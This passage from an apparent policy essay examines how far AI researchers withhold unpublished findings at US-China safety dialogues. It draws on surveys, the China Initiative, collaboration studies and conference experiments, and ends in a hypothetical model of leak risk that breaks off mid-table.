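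People also talk for reasons that aren't in the models. Scientists like to solve problems and to have their peers think well of them. Peter Lee, who told Chinese physicists about his classified work, blamed "scientific enthusiasm" rather than any hope of a useful reply. Someone who enjoys explaining an idea may keep talking even when the listener has nothing to offer.

But researchers' own interests can also make them more discreet. Von Hippel points out that engineers who hope to be hired elsewhere should help people at other companies without giving away their employer's vital secrets, because no one wants to hire someone who is likely to betray them too. Later research on American specialty steel companies and minimills supported the view that employees generally trade information in ways that serve their employers. In AI, some early employees own enough stock to care a lot about their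 company's value, and engineers who leak secrets risk losing their jobs and possibly being prosecuted.

But these pressures protect an employer's secrets better than a country's. A hiring manager in California may distrust someone who gave away her last employer's methods, but he has little reason to mind that she helped a Chinese professor with an idea her employer didn't mind sharing. A government can change this by attaching personal penalties to such conversations, as China does when it limits researchers' travel and makes them report whom they met. But a researcher who faces punishment for saying too much and gets no credit for helping may refuse even a question that both her employer and her government would have been happy for her to answer.

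## How much researchers hold back

Economic models can't settle whether an engineer will answer a question over coffee, because she may be more talkative or more timid than her interests suggest. Some researchers have instead asked scientists what they share, while others have tracked careers and publications as relations between the United States and China worsened. These studies examine whether scientists keep quiet about results, avoid certain people or avoid certain topics. The 2023 argument is about keeping quiet, but most of the evidence on US-China rivalry is about avoiding people and topics, which is easier to see in public records.

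### Telling others before publication

More than 67% of academics in a survey published in 2018 had disclosed findings before publication, according to Georgia Tech's press release *Letting the Cat Out of the Bag*. Jerry Thursby and three colleagues surveyed more than 7,100 researchers in nine fields. Mathematicians were the most likely to disclose findings early, at 78%, and computer scientists were the least likely, at 43%.

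Accounts of the survey differ on what counts as disclosure. Georgia Tech describes informal sharing with peers before any public presentation, but Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication* includes conference talks and preprints. We therefore can't tell from the 43% how many computer scientists discuss unpublished work in private. The figure may also be out of date for AI, where many researchers now post papers online before peer review.

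Fewer than 7% of respondents disclosed their work at the earliest conceptual stage. About 40% typically did so once they were sure the results were valid but before they had submitted a paper. This willingness to discuss unpublished insights seems to be common among academics, though Guest and colleagues treated it as an exception in a footnote.

Researchers most often shared work early to get feedback. Some wanted to claim credit before a competitor could, find collaborators, or discourage others from working on the same problem. Computer scientists and mathematicians also shared early to draw people into related work. According to Physics World, the researchers who shared least were the most worried that someone else would publish first.

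Marie Thursby, who co-wrote the survey, suggested that researchers may worry less if their work needs such powerful equipment that a rival couldn't overtake them. If so, an engineer at a company with a huge computing cluster might talk freely to a professor who could never train a comparable model, but would have more reason to be careful with someone from a large Chinese developer.

### One colleague or a whole room

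Scientists who hold back in presentations may share more in private. In *Specific and General Information Sharing Among Competing Academic Researchers*, Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues (2013) used a 2007 survey of 1,173 academic bio-scientists in Germany and the United Kingdom to compare answering a colleague's request for information with presenting unpublished results to an audience. Respondents had received an average of 8.3 requests for information from outside their organisations in the previous year.

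Haeussler and colleagues model a private request as the first of two favours. A scientist who helps a competitor makes it more likely that he will solve her research problem first, but he may have something useful for her later. If she expects him to return the favour, she does better by helping when

α > (δ₁W + c) / (δ₁W + c + δ₂W + V)

Here α is the chance that they will deal with each other again and that he will then have information she wants. W is the value of the prize for solving the problem, such as a publication or a patent. Helping him lowers her chance of winning by δ₁ and uses c worth of her time and materials. His later help raises her chance of winning by δ₂ and gives her information worth V for other purposes.

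Suppose the prize is worth 100, each favour shifts the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, c is 2 and V is 8. She should help if α is above 12/30, or 40%. If the prize doubles, the threshold rises to 44%.

The larger prize also makes him less likely to return the favour. He will do so only if he would lose more by damaging his reputation than by helping. If he would lose as much by helping as she does, the damage to his reputation has to exceed 12 with the smaller prize and 22 with the larger one. Reputation is probably a weaker guarantee between an American and a Chinese researcher than between two people whose colleagues all know each other.

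Someone who presents to a room doesn't need a favour in return. She gets feedback and public credit straight away, but she can't be sure who is listening or whether they will acknowledge her work. The survey found these differences between the two settings:

| Factor | Answering one colleague | Presenting to a room |
|---|---|---|
| Tougher competition in the field | Less sharing | Less sharing |
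| Patents matter more for reputation | Less sharing | Less sharing, with a stronger effect |
| Being a professor, usually with tenure | More sharing | No clear effect |
| Larger research team | More sharing, mainly in very large teams | Less sharing |
| A belief that colleagues share openly | More sharing | More sharing, with a stronger effect |

The survey supports the idea that competition makes scientists share less, but the effect looks small. Before adjustment for other factors, the correlations between perceived competition and the answers about sharing were all below 0.08. In one check, the effect of competition on presenting to a room was no longer statistically significant. The survey also measured how willing scientists said they were to share, not what they did, and most of the people invited to take part never replied.

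Scientists shared less if patents were important to their reputation, but the time they spent advising companies made no measurable difference. Haeussler and colleagues think patents matter more for presentations than for private sharing because showing a result in public can make it impossible to patent, while telling one person privately may not. AI researchers with commercial secrets may likewise be more guarded in a talk than in the conversation afterwards. If so, careful presentations at a safety dialogue would be weak evidence of what participants tell each other in private.

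Researchers don't always stay silent when their employers want them to. In *“Open science” meets commercial realities*, an interview study of synthetic biologists in Australia, one scientist recalls a commercialisation office that wanted the research group to "say nothing" until a certain point in the patenting process. The scientist responded that "we cannot do that as academics". Some university scientists ignored the office or worked around it. Few would have called this leaking, since presenting results was part of their job.

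### The China Initiative

None of these surveys included questions about foreign rivals. The China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 to combat Chinese economic espionage, is the clearest test of how suspicion between countries affects American scientists.

Some China Initiative cases concerned espionage, including the one against Xu Yanjun, the intelligence officer who invited aviation engineers to give talks. But according to *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), in practice the initiative mostly targeted academics of Chinese origin over "research integrity". Scientists were usually accused of not mentioning ties to Chinese institutions when they applied for federal grants. By the paper's count, the authorities had openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and criminally charged two dozen.

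The results in court were mixed. When MIT Technology Review examined 77 cases in December 2021, about a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. That month a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of tax offences and of lying about his links to a Chinese talent programme, though prosecutors had not accused him of giving away secrets.

Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at MIT, was the best-known defendant to be cleared before trial. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group broke up. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy* (2026) describes Chen and Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, as falsely accused scientists who spent years clearing their names. A jury convicted Tao on several counts in 2022, but the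 trial judge threw out most of the verdict and an appeals court overturned the rest in 2024.

The Justice Department ended the programme in February 2022. Its national security chief, Matthew Olsen, said it had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. Xie and colleagues thought that much of the activity had continued after the name was dropped. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to set up a similar programme, but the Senate never voted on it.

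These cases gave scientists reason to fear contact with China, even if they had no secrets. Professors who followed Chen's case could learn that a mistake on a form might lead to their arrest, but little about which technical details to keep to themselves.

### Fear among scientists of Chinese origin

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Their main results were:

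| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Does not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worries about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Has thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Is afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Wants to avoid applying for federal grants (among those who have had one) | 45% |

These figures are probably too high for Chinese-origin scientists as a whole. Xie and colleagues ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's case, and had no complete list of such scientists to sample at random. They warn that frightened people may have been more likely to respond, and that respondents may have given the answers they thought were expected. Two similar surveys produced broadly consistent results.

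The survey questions were mainly about feelings and plans, so the results tell us more about what researchers avoid doing than about what they avoid saying. The question most relevant to speech was why people felt unsafe. The most common reason, at 67%, was American government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers. Only 31% feared that someone might report what they said or did to the American or Chinese government, and 37% feared that either government might retaliate against their family, friends or collaborators for what they said or did.

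Of the 445 respondents who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, while 66% worried that their work with Chinese researchers or institutions would bring them under suspicion. Faculty in engineering and computer science were particularly likely to consider avoiding grants.

Some scientists left the United States. Xie and colleagues used the institutional affiliations on 2.3 million papers to estimate how many Chinese-origin scientists returned to China each year. By 2018, the annual number of junior scientists going back was already four to five times its 2005–2010 level. It then rose faster, reaching five to six times that level by 2021 in most fields. The rise before 2018 shows that many had other reasons to return, such as better funding in China.

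Song-Chun Zhu ran a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, before returning to China, where he now leads an AI institute at Peking University. It is hard to say how much American suspicion influenced his decision, though a widely shared article in China sarcastically thanked Donald Trump for it. Researchers who move take all their knowledge with them, including tacit knowledge. If fear of espionage leads people like Zhu to leave, China may gain more know-how from their move than it would have gained from what they stopped sharing.

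### Avoiding people

Scientists can respond to the same fear by dropping Chinese partners. In *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied what happened after the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began investigating scientists' foreign ties in 2018. They followed more than 113,000 scientists from 2015 to 2021 and compared those who had worked with people in China to those whose foreign collaborators were elsewhere.

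The scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive, especially when their papers were weighted by citations. ABC 17 News reported a 10% fall in citation impact. The decline was largest in fields that had received more NIH money and collaborated more with China.

Jia and colleagues also interviewed scientists. *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that interviewees were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese partners, and lost talented colleagues and access to laboratories and equipment as a result. The interviews are direct evidence that scientists avoided contact, but not that they withheld confidential information, because those who dropped a partner may never have had any to share.

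Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found a similar decline among ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States. Their productivity fell by 8–11%, and they became 10% more likely to leave. Ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes. Researchers based in China saw no such decline in productivity. Flynn and colleagues think formal policy changes can't fully explain these patterns, and that people were also reacting to perceived hostility.

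Citations are one measure of how knowledge moves between the two countries. Scientists in China began citing American research less often, while American scientists on average cited Chinese research as much as before. The papers were available to anyone with access to the journals, so secrecy can't explain the change. Chinese scientists may have heard about fewer American papers, found more good work at home, or become less willing to cite American authors.

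Philippe Aghion and colleagues reported in 2023 that the average quality of publications fell among Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans. These researchers turned to other co-authors and did more basic research. Flynn and colleagues found that researchers in China remained productive, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Researchers who lose the co-authors who made their best papers possible can still publish as many papers as before.

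The pandemic makes all these results harder to interpret. China kept its borders largely closed for longer than most countries, so an American scientist with collaborators in Beijing may have lost more working time than one with collaborators in Berlin, regardless of any fear of investigation. Jia and colleagues' comparison between scientists with Chinese and other foreign collaborators can't remove that difference.

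### Avoiding topics

After his case collapsed, Gang Chen moved from semiconductor research towards fluid dynamics. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) investigated whether other scientists also changed subjects. They studied 6,926 American-based scientists who had co-written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013. They matched this group with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors all worked in other countries.

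They measured changes of topic by the journals a scientist cited. If a new paper cited very different journals from her earlier work, she had probably changed subject. From 2019, scientists with Chinese co-authors moved further from their earlier topics than the comparison group did. These scientists also received 17.5% less federal research money a year than the comparison group, after adjustment for other factors. By the end of 2021, 92% of them were still publishing, compared with 95% of the comparison group.

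Scientists may change topics to get funding rather than out of fear. To check this, Li and colleagues looked only at papers published after tensions rose but before the scientist's next grant, and still found larger changes in topic among scientists with Chinese co-authors. A new grant therefore could not have paid for the new topic, but a scientist may still have changed topics early because she expected her old one would no longer attract funding.

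Changing topics protected some scientists from losing funding, but not all. In the fields where the most people had stopped publishing, including nanotechnology and electronic hardware, scientists changed topics more, but those who did lost even more funding. Among scientists of Asian descent, those with Chinese co-authors were no more likely to change topics than those without. Li and colleagues suggest that Asian scientists without Chinese collaborators may have felt the same pressure to change.

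Researchers may keep more knowledge from a rival country by avoiding a sensitive topic than by avoiding particular people. A scientist who leaves a sensitive field still knows her old findings, but she will have fewer new ones to share with anyone, including American colleagues. Any secrecy the United States gains this way therefore comes with a loss of research.

### Joint papers in AI

These studies cover science in general or medical research, and AI may be different. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. But it grew by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the slowest growth since 2010.

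More recent counts from NeurIPS show little sign of a collapse in US-China collaboration. In January 2026 Wired reported that 141 of the 5,290 papers at the 2025 conference had authors from institutions in both countries, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. The number of joint papers rose slightly, while their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. Wired used an AI tool to sort the papers, so small differences between the years may be errors. Both conferences took place before the dispute over NeurIPS's sanctions rule in March 2026.

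Neither source separates safety research from other work on AI. The counts also classify papers by institution, not nationality. A paper by a Chinese doctoral student at Stanford and her American supervisor doesn't count as a collaboration between the countries. If she takes a job in Beijing before the paper comes out and lists her new employer, the paper might count as one.

### Companies that publish less

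AI companies have become more secretive for reasons that often have little to do with China. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had started delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and requiring researchers to persuade more colleagues before they could publish. Former and current staff said the company wanted to protect its lead over competitors.

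Meta had long released the weights of its main models, but in July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it made open. A company can let anyone download a model's weights and still say very little about how it trained the model.

Chinese companies vary in how much they share. DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper in Nature in September 2025, with more detail about training than the original. In the same month Alibaba, which had released many models openly, offered its largest, Qwen3-Max, only as an online service.

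These policies are the most direct evidence that AI results are being withheld, but they reflect employers' decisions rather than individual researchers' restraint. They can also give researchers more to reveal in conversation. Suppose a laboratory produces one publishable insight a week. If papers normally come out a month after the work is done, about four insights are awaiting publication at any time, compared with about 26 if the delay is six months. Employees who attend a meeting then know more that the other participants haven't read, and some of it may no longer feel very secret after months of use.

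### Fewer joint papers and the secrets they can't count

None of the studies described here observed what AI researchers held back at a US-China meeting. That would require knowing both what participants could have said and what they did say. An interviewer could ask them privately before a dialogue which unpublished findings they would be willing to discuss, then ask afterwards which ones came up. The Chatham House rule would allow this as long as the results didn't identify anyone. But a participant who had given away her employer's secret would have good reason not to admit it, even anonymously.

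The number of joint papers is a poor measure of how much researchers hold back, because a paper contains what its authors wanted to make public. Suppose American professors write 100 papers a year with Chinese colleagues, and ten company engineers each tell a Chinese acquaintance one secret. If fear halves the professors' joint work but doesn't affect the engineers, the number of papers drops to 50 while all ten secrets are still shared. If fear only stops the engineers from sharing secrets, the number of papers stays at 100.

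Still, fewer joint projects could reduce leaks in some cases, because when a long project ends, the researchers also lose a way to share tacit knowledge. The papers can't show how much tacit knowledge the researchers shared, or whether any of it was confidential.

Fear may also stop harmless conversations before it stops risky ones. Suppose a professor values explaining her published work to a Chinese colleague at 2, and an engineer values trading an unpublished trick for help with his own problem at 10. If both rate the personal risk of any contact with a Chinese institution at 5, the professor stays away and the engineer talks. If the engineer also fears a penalty for revealing the trick, and that adds another 10 to his risk, he keeps quiet too.

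The effect of fear depends on whether researchers are afraid of being seen with someone or of telling them too much. The survey by Xie and colleagues suggests that many scientists feared contact and paperwork. Li and colleagues found that scientists reacted more strongly in sensitive fields, which partly suggests a fear of telling too much, but they studied people who published their research. Both studies concern academics, whereas companies hold many of the most valuable secrets in AI. A Chinese-born professor may have much more reason to fear an investigation than an American-born engineer at a leading AI company, though the engineer is more likely to know something a Chinese developer would want.

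## Does restraint reduce what leaks at a meeting?

Fear of a rival protects a secret at a meeting only if the person who is afraid knows the secret and would otherwise have shared it. If a professor is afraid but knows no secrets, and the engineer who knows them isn't afraid, fear protects nothing. How much restraint achieves therefore depends on what the people holding back know, and on how else a rival could learn it.

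### Two arguments in one

Guest and colleagues conclude that a safety dialogue adds little to the spread of capabilities, based on two arguments about different kinds of knowledge.

One argument concerns insights that a researcher is happy to share. She can publish these in a paper, so the dialogue is redundant and it makes no difference how careful she is there. The other concerns secrets that she wants to keep. These won't appear in any paper, but they could get out in a dialogue, and only her silence prevents that.

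Only the second argument depends on restraint. The first would hold even if American and Chinese researchers were no more careful with each other than with anyone else. But if companies stopped publishing, the first argument would cover less and less, and the conclusion would depend almost entirely on how well people keep quiet.

Few people would dispute either argument in the clearest cases. A researcher whose paper goes online next week gives away very little by explaining it today. An engineer who knows exactly which method her company values most is unlikely to describe it to a competitor. The dispute is about the cases in between, where people have knowledge they would gladly share but haven't published, would withhold if they realised it was sensitive, or give away in pieces. People also sometimes let slip secrets they are trying to keep.

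### Willing to share, but not in print

The first premise, that researchers who want to share an insight can already do so, doesn't cover unfinished papers, tricks too small to write up, or work that an employer or government keeps secret, as in Peter Lee's case.

Guest and colleagues can reply that an early remark about a coming paper gives the listener a head start of only a few weeks or months. This is a good reply for a professor who already has a draft. It doesn't apply to small tricks that nobody plans to publish, or to methods that an employer means to keep secret. If nobody mentioned these, a listener might have to rediscover them or do without them.

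Publishing an insight also doesn't guarantee that a rival will notice it. A laboratory can read any of the thousands of papers at NeurIPS but can't try them all. If a participant says over lunch that her team uses the method in one particular paper, she reveals no unpublished method, but she does tell her listener which paper to try first.

If people learn little from meetings that they couldn't have read, these gaps hardly matter. Economists have found two unusual ways to check.

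### Evidence that meeting in person moves knowledge

People who go to conferences differ from people who stay at home, so comparing the two groups reveals little about what a conference adds. Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018) avoided this problem in *Lost in the Storm* by studying a cancelled conference. The American Political Science Association called off its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before the start, as Hurricane Isaac approached. The organisers had already published the programme, which showed who would have been there.

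The study compared people due to attend the cancelled meeting with participants in the association's three previous meetings. It used a similar political science conference, held as usual every year, to account for general trends. The cancellation reduced a participant's chance of later writing a paper with another participant by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. By a simpler calculation, 76 pairs who would have worked together did not.

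The loss was clearest among people from different institutions. By one estimate, holding the conference doubled the chance that a participant would later write with someone else working on the same theme, though the effect was smaller and statistically unclear among the people most certain to have attended. Appearing in the same session made no detectable difference, so participants may have found many of their co-authors in corridors and restaurants.

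Total output didn't clearly fall, and the political scientists who missed the meeting seem to have found other co-authors. This gives Guest and colleagues some support, since people who lose one opportunity to share ideas find another. But when the worry is that knowledge will reach a particular rival, the change of co-authors matters a great deal, because it can determine whether a researcher explains her work to someone in Beijing or to someone down the hall.

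Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2020) followed 29,142 papers in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, a companion study of the same cancellation. Presenting a paper at the conference raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. So a meeting affects which work people notice, as well as whom they work with. But some of the extra citations may be courtesies to new acquaintances, and a citation doesn't show that anyone used the result.

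These findings carry over to safety dialogues only in part. The political scientists wanted to collaborate and had no secrets to protect. A useful remark takes seconds but co-authoring a paper takes months, so a count of joint papers would miss most leaks. The 2012 programme was also much larger, with about 4,200 people, and the 76 lost collaborations are fewer than one per 100,000 possible pairs. At that rate, a dialogue with 30 participants, or 435 pairs, would almost never produce a collaboration. But 30 people who spend two days together will nearly all talk to each other, which 4,200 people can't do.

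The second check was an experiment that Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) describe in *Engineering serendipity*. In early 2012, they ran a symposium on medical imaging at a large American university for scientists who wanted to apply for a research grant. They randomly assigned 402 participants to one of three evenings and one of four rooms. Those in a room spent two 45-minute sessions explaining their ideas to each other in front of posters, while electronic badges recorded who stood face to face with whom. Afterwards every participant received a booklet of all the posters, so the only difference between people who had shared a room and those who had not was the chance to talk.

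Lane and colleagues came close to directly testing whether conversation is redundant once the written version is available. They tracked the publications of 15,817 pairs of scientists from 2013 to 2018. To measure learning, they used the standard subject keywords that librarians and software attach to medical papers, and counted those that appeared on one scientist's papers before the symposium and on the other's only afterwards.

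On average, sharing a room had no clear effect on this measure. It mattered for pairs who already had some topics in common, but not too many. If they talked, the share of their later keywords that one had picked up from the other rose from 4.1% to 7.7%. That is about six new keywords per scientist, roughly as many as a single paper has. Pairs with very little in common showed no measurable gain, perhaps because they couldn't use what they heard. Pairs who already knew much the same things showed no measurable gain either. This was one of several subgroup comparisons, so chance could have produced the result.

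Scientists from the same clinical field, however, cited each other less after talking. Lane and colleagues think that these scientists saw each other as competitors. They may still have learned from each other, since a competitor who uses an idea he heard at a poster has a reason not to say where he got it. The size of the effect is doubtful, because the statistical model predicts about minus two citations for each pair of these scientists, which is impossible.

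Using the same experiment, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017), in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, found that sharing a room for 90 minutes raised a pair's chance of applying jointly for a grant from 0.16% to 0.28%. The increase was larger for people with the same specialty. It occurred even though these scientists worked at the same university or its hospitals and could have met at any time.

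An American and a Chinese safety researcher may well have the partial overlap that helped in the experiment, since they use similar methods on different systems. Two engineers who train leading models are more like the scientists from the same field. But Lane and colleagues say their setting may be a best case. The organisers designed the evening to make people talk, grant money was on offer, and participants could easily meet again the following week. Above all, nobody had a reason to keep quiet, so the experiment gives an idea of what people learn from each other when they want to share.

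Evidence from computer science is closer to AI, though less direct. *Like stars* (Poege, 2025) uses conference papers published since the 1990s to study how companies learn from the scientists they meet. Direct flights affect which scientists attend a conference, and therefore which ideas a company is exposed to there, regardless of what the company already wanted to know. Companies did learn from conferences, but only if they participated intensively. An earlier version (2022) identifies personal connections as the key channel and finds that companies need active participation and a good reputation to form them.

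A company that sends someone to sit at the back of a large conference and take notes may therefore gain little. A small dialogue is different because every participant is expected to contribute and get to know the others. None of these studies observed a secret leaking, but they make it hard to argue that a meeting adds nothing whenever the same information is available in writing.

### Remarks that seem harmless

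The second premise, that unwilling researchers will stay silent, fails when a speaker doesn't realise that a remark is sensitive. This can happen with safety techniques that also make models more capable. Some ordinary questions are awkward even for a speaker who does realise. Guest and Williams point out that participants may want to discuss which research areas companies are investing in, but can hardly do so without revealing something about what those companies' systems can do.

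Rivalry may reduce leaks, because fear can protect secrets better than good judgement does. A participant who can't tell which facts are sensitive can refuse to discuss any of her technical work. That protects even the secrets she doesn't recognise, which a more confident colleague would give away. But it also means she says nothing useful about safety.

A speaker may also give away one part of a secret, which makes sense only alongside other parts. The listener from earlier has eight equally likely guesses about how a rival trained its model. At breakfast, one of the rival's engineers complains about how long it takes to check the model's answers, which rules out four guesses. Later, a colleague mentions that the company has stopped buying a certain kind of data, which rules out two more. In the evening, a third says her team has doubled in size, which leaves one. None of the three has described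 the method, and each could reasonably think her remark gave little away.

This takes an attentive listener and three well-chosen remarks. Most overheard fragments don't fit together so neatly, and some are wrong. A rival can also collect fragments all year from job advertisements, product announcements and papers, so a meeting matters most when it supplies what those sources lack. Ordinary self-restraint is poorly suited to preventing this, because each speaker judges only her own remark and doesn't know what her colleagues have said.

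Meals are also where organisers hope people will relax. Guest and colleagues recommend shared meals, excursions and a neutral location where participants feel comfortable speaking freely. They note that Pugwash used a busy social programme to create more opportunities for informal conversation. They want participants to see themselves as seeking the truth together rather than negotiating. *Report on the Future of Conferences* (2023) claims that impromptu discussions provide ideas "difficult to acquire in any other fashion". This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it fits with the finding that political scientists gained nothing detectable from being in the same session.

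Small groups may be riskier still. Guest and colleagues suggest handing a stalled discussion to a few people with relevant expertise. They cite a specialist in unofficial diplomacy who thought Indian and Pakistani submariners might break a deadlock because their shared experience would help them trust each other. Engineers who train large models would have a similar bond and could understand each other's half-finished answers.

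So the same report relies on restraint and recommends conditions that weaken it, but the conflict is limited because trust can also make it easier to refuse. Strangers may say more than they should because they worry that "I can't talk about that" will sound hostile, while among people who know and respect each other it's an ordinary thing to say. Guest and colleagues also propose clear guidelines against sharing technical details that could speed up capabilities, which give participants a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on how they feel about the person asking.

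### Listeners who come to collect

Rivalry changes how people listen as well as how they speak. Engineers supplied the questions in the Xu case, and a government could similarly brief a scientist before a dialogue or question him when he got home, even if he was not a spy and did not want to help. A remark he would not have known how to use would then reach someone who could use it.

Organisers can try to choose participants who follow the rules, as Guest and colleagues advise. That helps them judge how a person is likely to behave in the room, but they will know much less about whom he will have to report to. Interpreters also hear the discussion, and Guest and colleagues say good ones should understand machine learning as well as both languages.

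A government that wants to collect secrets has easier places to do it than a dialogue. A dialogue is small, the organisers know everyone's name, and the other participants expect to be careful. At a large conference, a collector can approach hundreds of people who have never thought about the subject. A dialogue is attractive to a collector mainly if it brings in people who seldom go to conferences, or who say more at a dialogue than they would elsewhere.

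Discretion at a dialogue also doesn't protect against approaches made afterwards. A participant goes home with some idea of what the others work on, and perhaps knows that one of them dislikes her manager. If he later offers her a job, she may accept it even if she said nothing technical during the two days of the meeting.

Guest and Williams considered only what might leak because of the topics on the agenda. They deliberately excluded the possibility that attending makes people more vulnerable to espionage, and said they would welcome work on how important it is. The hurricane study gives some reason for concern. Campos and colleagues found no sign that discussing a paper face to face improved papers that co-authors had already written. Instead, the conference seemed to help people find better partners. If dialogues work the same way, the introductions may matter more than anything said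 at the meeting.

Recruiters can usually manage without an introduction, though. If a recruiter would have hired someone with the same knowledge anyway, the dialogue has only changed which engineer moves. The introduction matters when few people have that knowledge and they ignore messages from strangers.

### Who comes, and what a rival learns elsewhere

Many participants in safety dialogues know few secrets. A professor who works with public models, or a specialist in regulation, can talk freely without helping anyone train a better system. Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers might invite only researchers who aren't directly advancing the frontier, unless a dialogue particularly needs those who are. Because people can't reveal what they don't know, this probably reduces leaks more reliably than asking participants to be discreet.

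But they also advise organisers to choose people with good connections to the groups the dialogue is meant to influence. For a dialogue about the risks of advanced AI, those groups include the leading developers. The participants who could do most to change how a company behaves are often the ones who know most about how it trains its models.

The most careful people may also stay away, or their employers may keep them at home. This removes some secrets from the meeting, but it doesn't reduce leaks in proportion, because the people who still attend are less careful on average. For example, ten engineers might each know one secret. Five are cautious and have a 2% chance of revealing theirs at a meeting, while the other five have a 10% chance. If all ten attend, the expected number of secrets revealed is 0.6. If the cautious five stay at home, it is 0.5, so removing half of the secrets reduces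 expected leaks by only a sixth.

The other main reply is that a rival has better ways to learn than going to meetings. The routes differ in what they convey:

| Route | What a rival can get from it | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Finished methods and a few reported failures | Small tricks, and results that employers hold back |
| Open weights | A working model to run and adapt | How the developer made it |
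| Distillation | Some of a model's abilities | The original training method, and models not offered to outsiders |
| Hiring | Most of what a person knows, including tacit knowledge | Files and secrets that the person may not lawfully bring |
| Conversation at a meeting | What works, what failed and what matters most | Exact recipes and most tacit knowledge |

Each of the first four routes probably conveys far more than safety dialogues do. A rival can get years of experience by hiring one engineer, or the result of a training run that cost millions of dollars by downloading a model. Cancelling a dialogue while leaving these routes open would do little to slow a rival down.

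What researchers say at a meeting can still be valuable to a rival, even when much knowledge already spreads by other routes. If the rival would have learned the same thing from a paper, the remark only saves time. But if no other route provides it, the amount of other knowledge those routes carry is irrelevant. Some routes even make a remark more valuable. A laboratory that has downloaded a competitor's model can measure how well it performs but may not know which of several training methods produced the result. One sentence at a meeting could identify the method, and the laboratory could check the answer against the model.

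### An estimate with invented numbers

No study has measured how often secrets leak at a US-China dialogue, so the numbers below are hypothetical and only illustrate how the parts of the argument fit together.

Suppose the participants at a meeting know 20 unpublished insights between them. Without restraint, each insight has a 10% chance of coming up in conversation, so two would come up on average. If restraint stops 80% of these, 0.4 remain. If a listener has a 25% chance of being able to use each one, the expected number of usable leaks is 0.1 per meeting, or one every ten meetings. Without restraint, it would be 0.5 per meeting.

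Now suppose that the speakers recognise only half of the insights as sensitive. Restraint works on those ten as before, and 0.2 of them come up. The other ten come up as often as they would have without restraint, which adds one more. That makes 1.2 insights voiced and 0.3 usable leaks. In general,

usable leaks = N × v × (1 − s × r) × u

N is the number of insights, v is the chance that each would come up without restraint, s is the share that speakers recognise as sensitive, r is the share of those that they hold back, and u is the chance that a listener can use what he hears.

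When speakers recognise only half of the sensitive insights, more discipline doesn't help much. Even if they never mentioned anything they knew to be sensitive, there would still be 0.25 usable leaks. If they instead learned to recognise half of what they had been missing, without becoming more disciplined, the figure would fall to 0.2. Rivalry may make people more disciplined, but a briefing from a knowledgeable colleague is more likely to help them recognise what is sensitive.

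The formula can also test the third premise, that a meeting between rivals might leak less than one between friends. Suppose that friends hold back 60% of the sensitive insights they recognise and rivals hold back 80%, but that rivals listen more purposefully and can use 40% of what they hear, compared with 25% for friends. If speakers recognise every sensitive insight, the rivals' meeting leaks 0.16 usable insights and the friends' meeting leaks 0.2. If they recognise only half, the rivals' meeting leaks more, at 0.48 against 0.35. Whether rivalry makes a meeting safer can therefore depend on how many sensitive insights the speakers recognise.

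Counting leaks gives a trick that will be published next month the same weight as a secret that might have lasted for years. Estimating the meeting's marginal effect requires weighting each leak by the months until the listener would have learned the same thing another way. If that is six months on average, 0.3 usable leaks per meeting give a rival a head start of 1.8 months. This figure adds up the time gained on individual insights, treating them all as equally valuable, so it doesn't mean that the rival's whole AI programme moves forward by 1.8 months.

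The table starts from this case and changes one input at a time:

| Input | Starting value | Values tried | Months of head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished insights in the room | 20 | 5 to 40 | 0.45 to 3.6 |
| Chance that each comes up without restraint | 10% | 5% to 20% | 0.9 to 3.6 |
| Share that speakers recognise as sensitive | 50% | 90% to 10% | 0.84 to 2.8 |
| Share of those that restraint stops | 80% | 95% to 50% | 1.6 to 2.3 |
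| Chance that a listener can use what he hears | 25% | 10% to 50% | 0.72 to 3.6 |
| Months until it would have arrived anyway | 6 | 1 to 24 | 0.3 to 7.2 |

The delay matters most because it has the widest range, from a few weeks for a paper that is nearly finished to several years for a method that nobody else is close to finding. Restraint matters least here because it has no effect on the half of the insights that speakers fail to recognise. Readers can change any values they find unreasonable, but the delay would have to be known quite precisely before another input became more important.

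The averages hide a connection between restraint and delay, however. The secrets that people guard most carefully are often the ones that would otherwise have stayed secret longest. So the 20 insights can be divided into three groups, still with a 10% chance of each coming up without restraint and a 25% chance that a listener can use it:

| Kind of insight | Number | Delay in months | Head start without restraint | Head start with restraint |
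|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker is happy to share it and will soon publish it | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
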